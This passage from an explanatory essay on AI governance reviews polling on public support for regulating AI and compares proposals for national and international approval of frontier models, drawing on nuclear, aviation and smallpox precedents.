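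In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of 3,513 British adults thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

Americans don't necessarily trust their government to use such a power well. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults and found that 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

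These results are strong evidence that most people don't want companies to decide alone, but weaker evidence that they support any particular bill, because the questions didn't describe a licensing system or say how long reviews would take. A 2026 poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, but that finding is about speed, not who should approve a model.

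Polls on superintelligence give a similar picture. In autumn 2025, a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The Institute campaigns for restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

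The Institute's October 2025 statement called for "strong public buy-in" before anyone developed superintelligence but didn't specify how to measure that support. A poll would be a poor method because people can answer in seconds without seeing any evidence. Cambridge's review board was much smaller than a poll's sample, but its members studied gene splicing for months before advising the council. A vote in Congress after public hearings would also be better than a poll, since voters could punish their representatives for the result.

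### People who can't vote for the approver

Even the strongest federal bill would leave the decision to the US government, and about 96% of the world's people live outside the US. Residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands were in this position when Starship debris fell there, but a frontier model could harm people in every country at once. A commerce secretary who approved one would be accountable to Americans and would have strong reason to give their jobs and security more weight than those of Kenyans or Brazilians.

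Other governments can keep a model off their own markets, as the EU can. This protects their citizens from some harms, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from using the model to attack, for example, a hospital in Nairobi. American approval also does not bind a developer in China, whose models could endanger Americans in the same way.

Developers have themselves suggested international control. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. The body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment. In September 2026, Altman called for government help to coordinate a treaty with China to slow AI development. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*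 that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act.

The international body that OpenAI's leaders described would have more authority over AI than the International Atomic Energy Agency has over nuclear power. The agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license reactors. The body for AI could restrict a model's deployment even if a government wanted it released.

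*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, makes a less ambitious proposal, in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. A country would pass if its own regulator enforced the agreed standards. Other members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from countries that failed, giving governments an economic reason to comply. National officials would still approve each model, using a standard that other countries had helped to write.

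The UN has been much more cautious. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, but gave it no power over any model.

Governments have rarely agreed to give up decisions about dangerous technology. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all potentially dangerous atomic activity, with no country able to veto penalties for cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working.

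Smallpox is a more encouraging case, because other governments have a formal part in deciding how much risk to accept from an accident that could reach their citizens. The last known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Scientists there need the World Health Organization's approval to experiment with the live virus. The organisation's member states debate whether to destroy the stocks, but they have repeatedly postponed a decision, and the arrangement depends on American and Russian cooperation.

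An international body wouldn't represent everyone equally. If each country had one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu would have far more influence than a citizen of India, and many governments don't answer to their own people. A treaty between only the United States and China would be easier to negotiate and would cover many of the leading developers, but it would leave out the governments of nearly four-fifths of the world's people.
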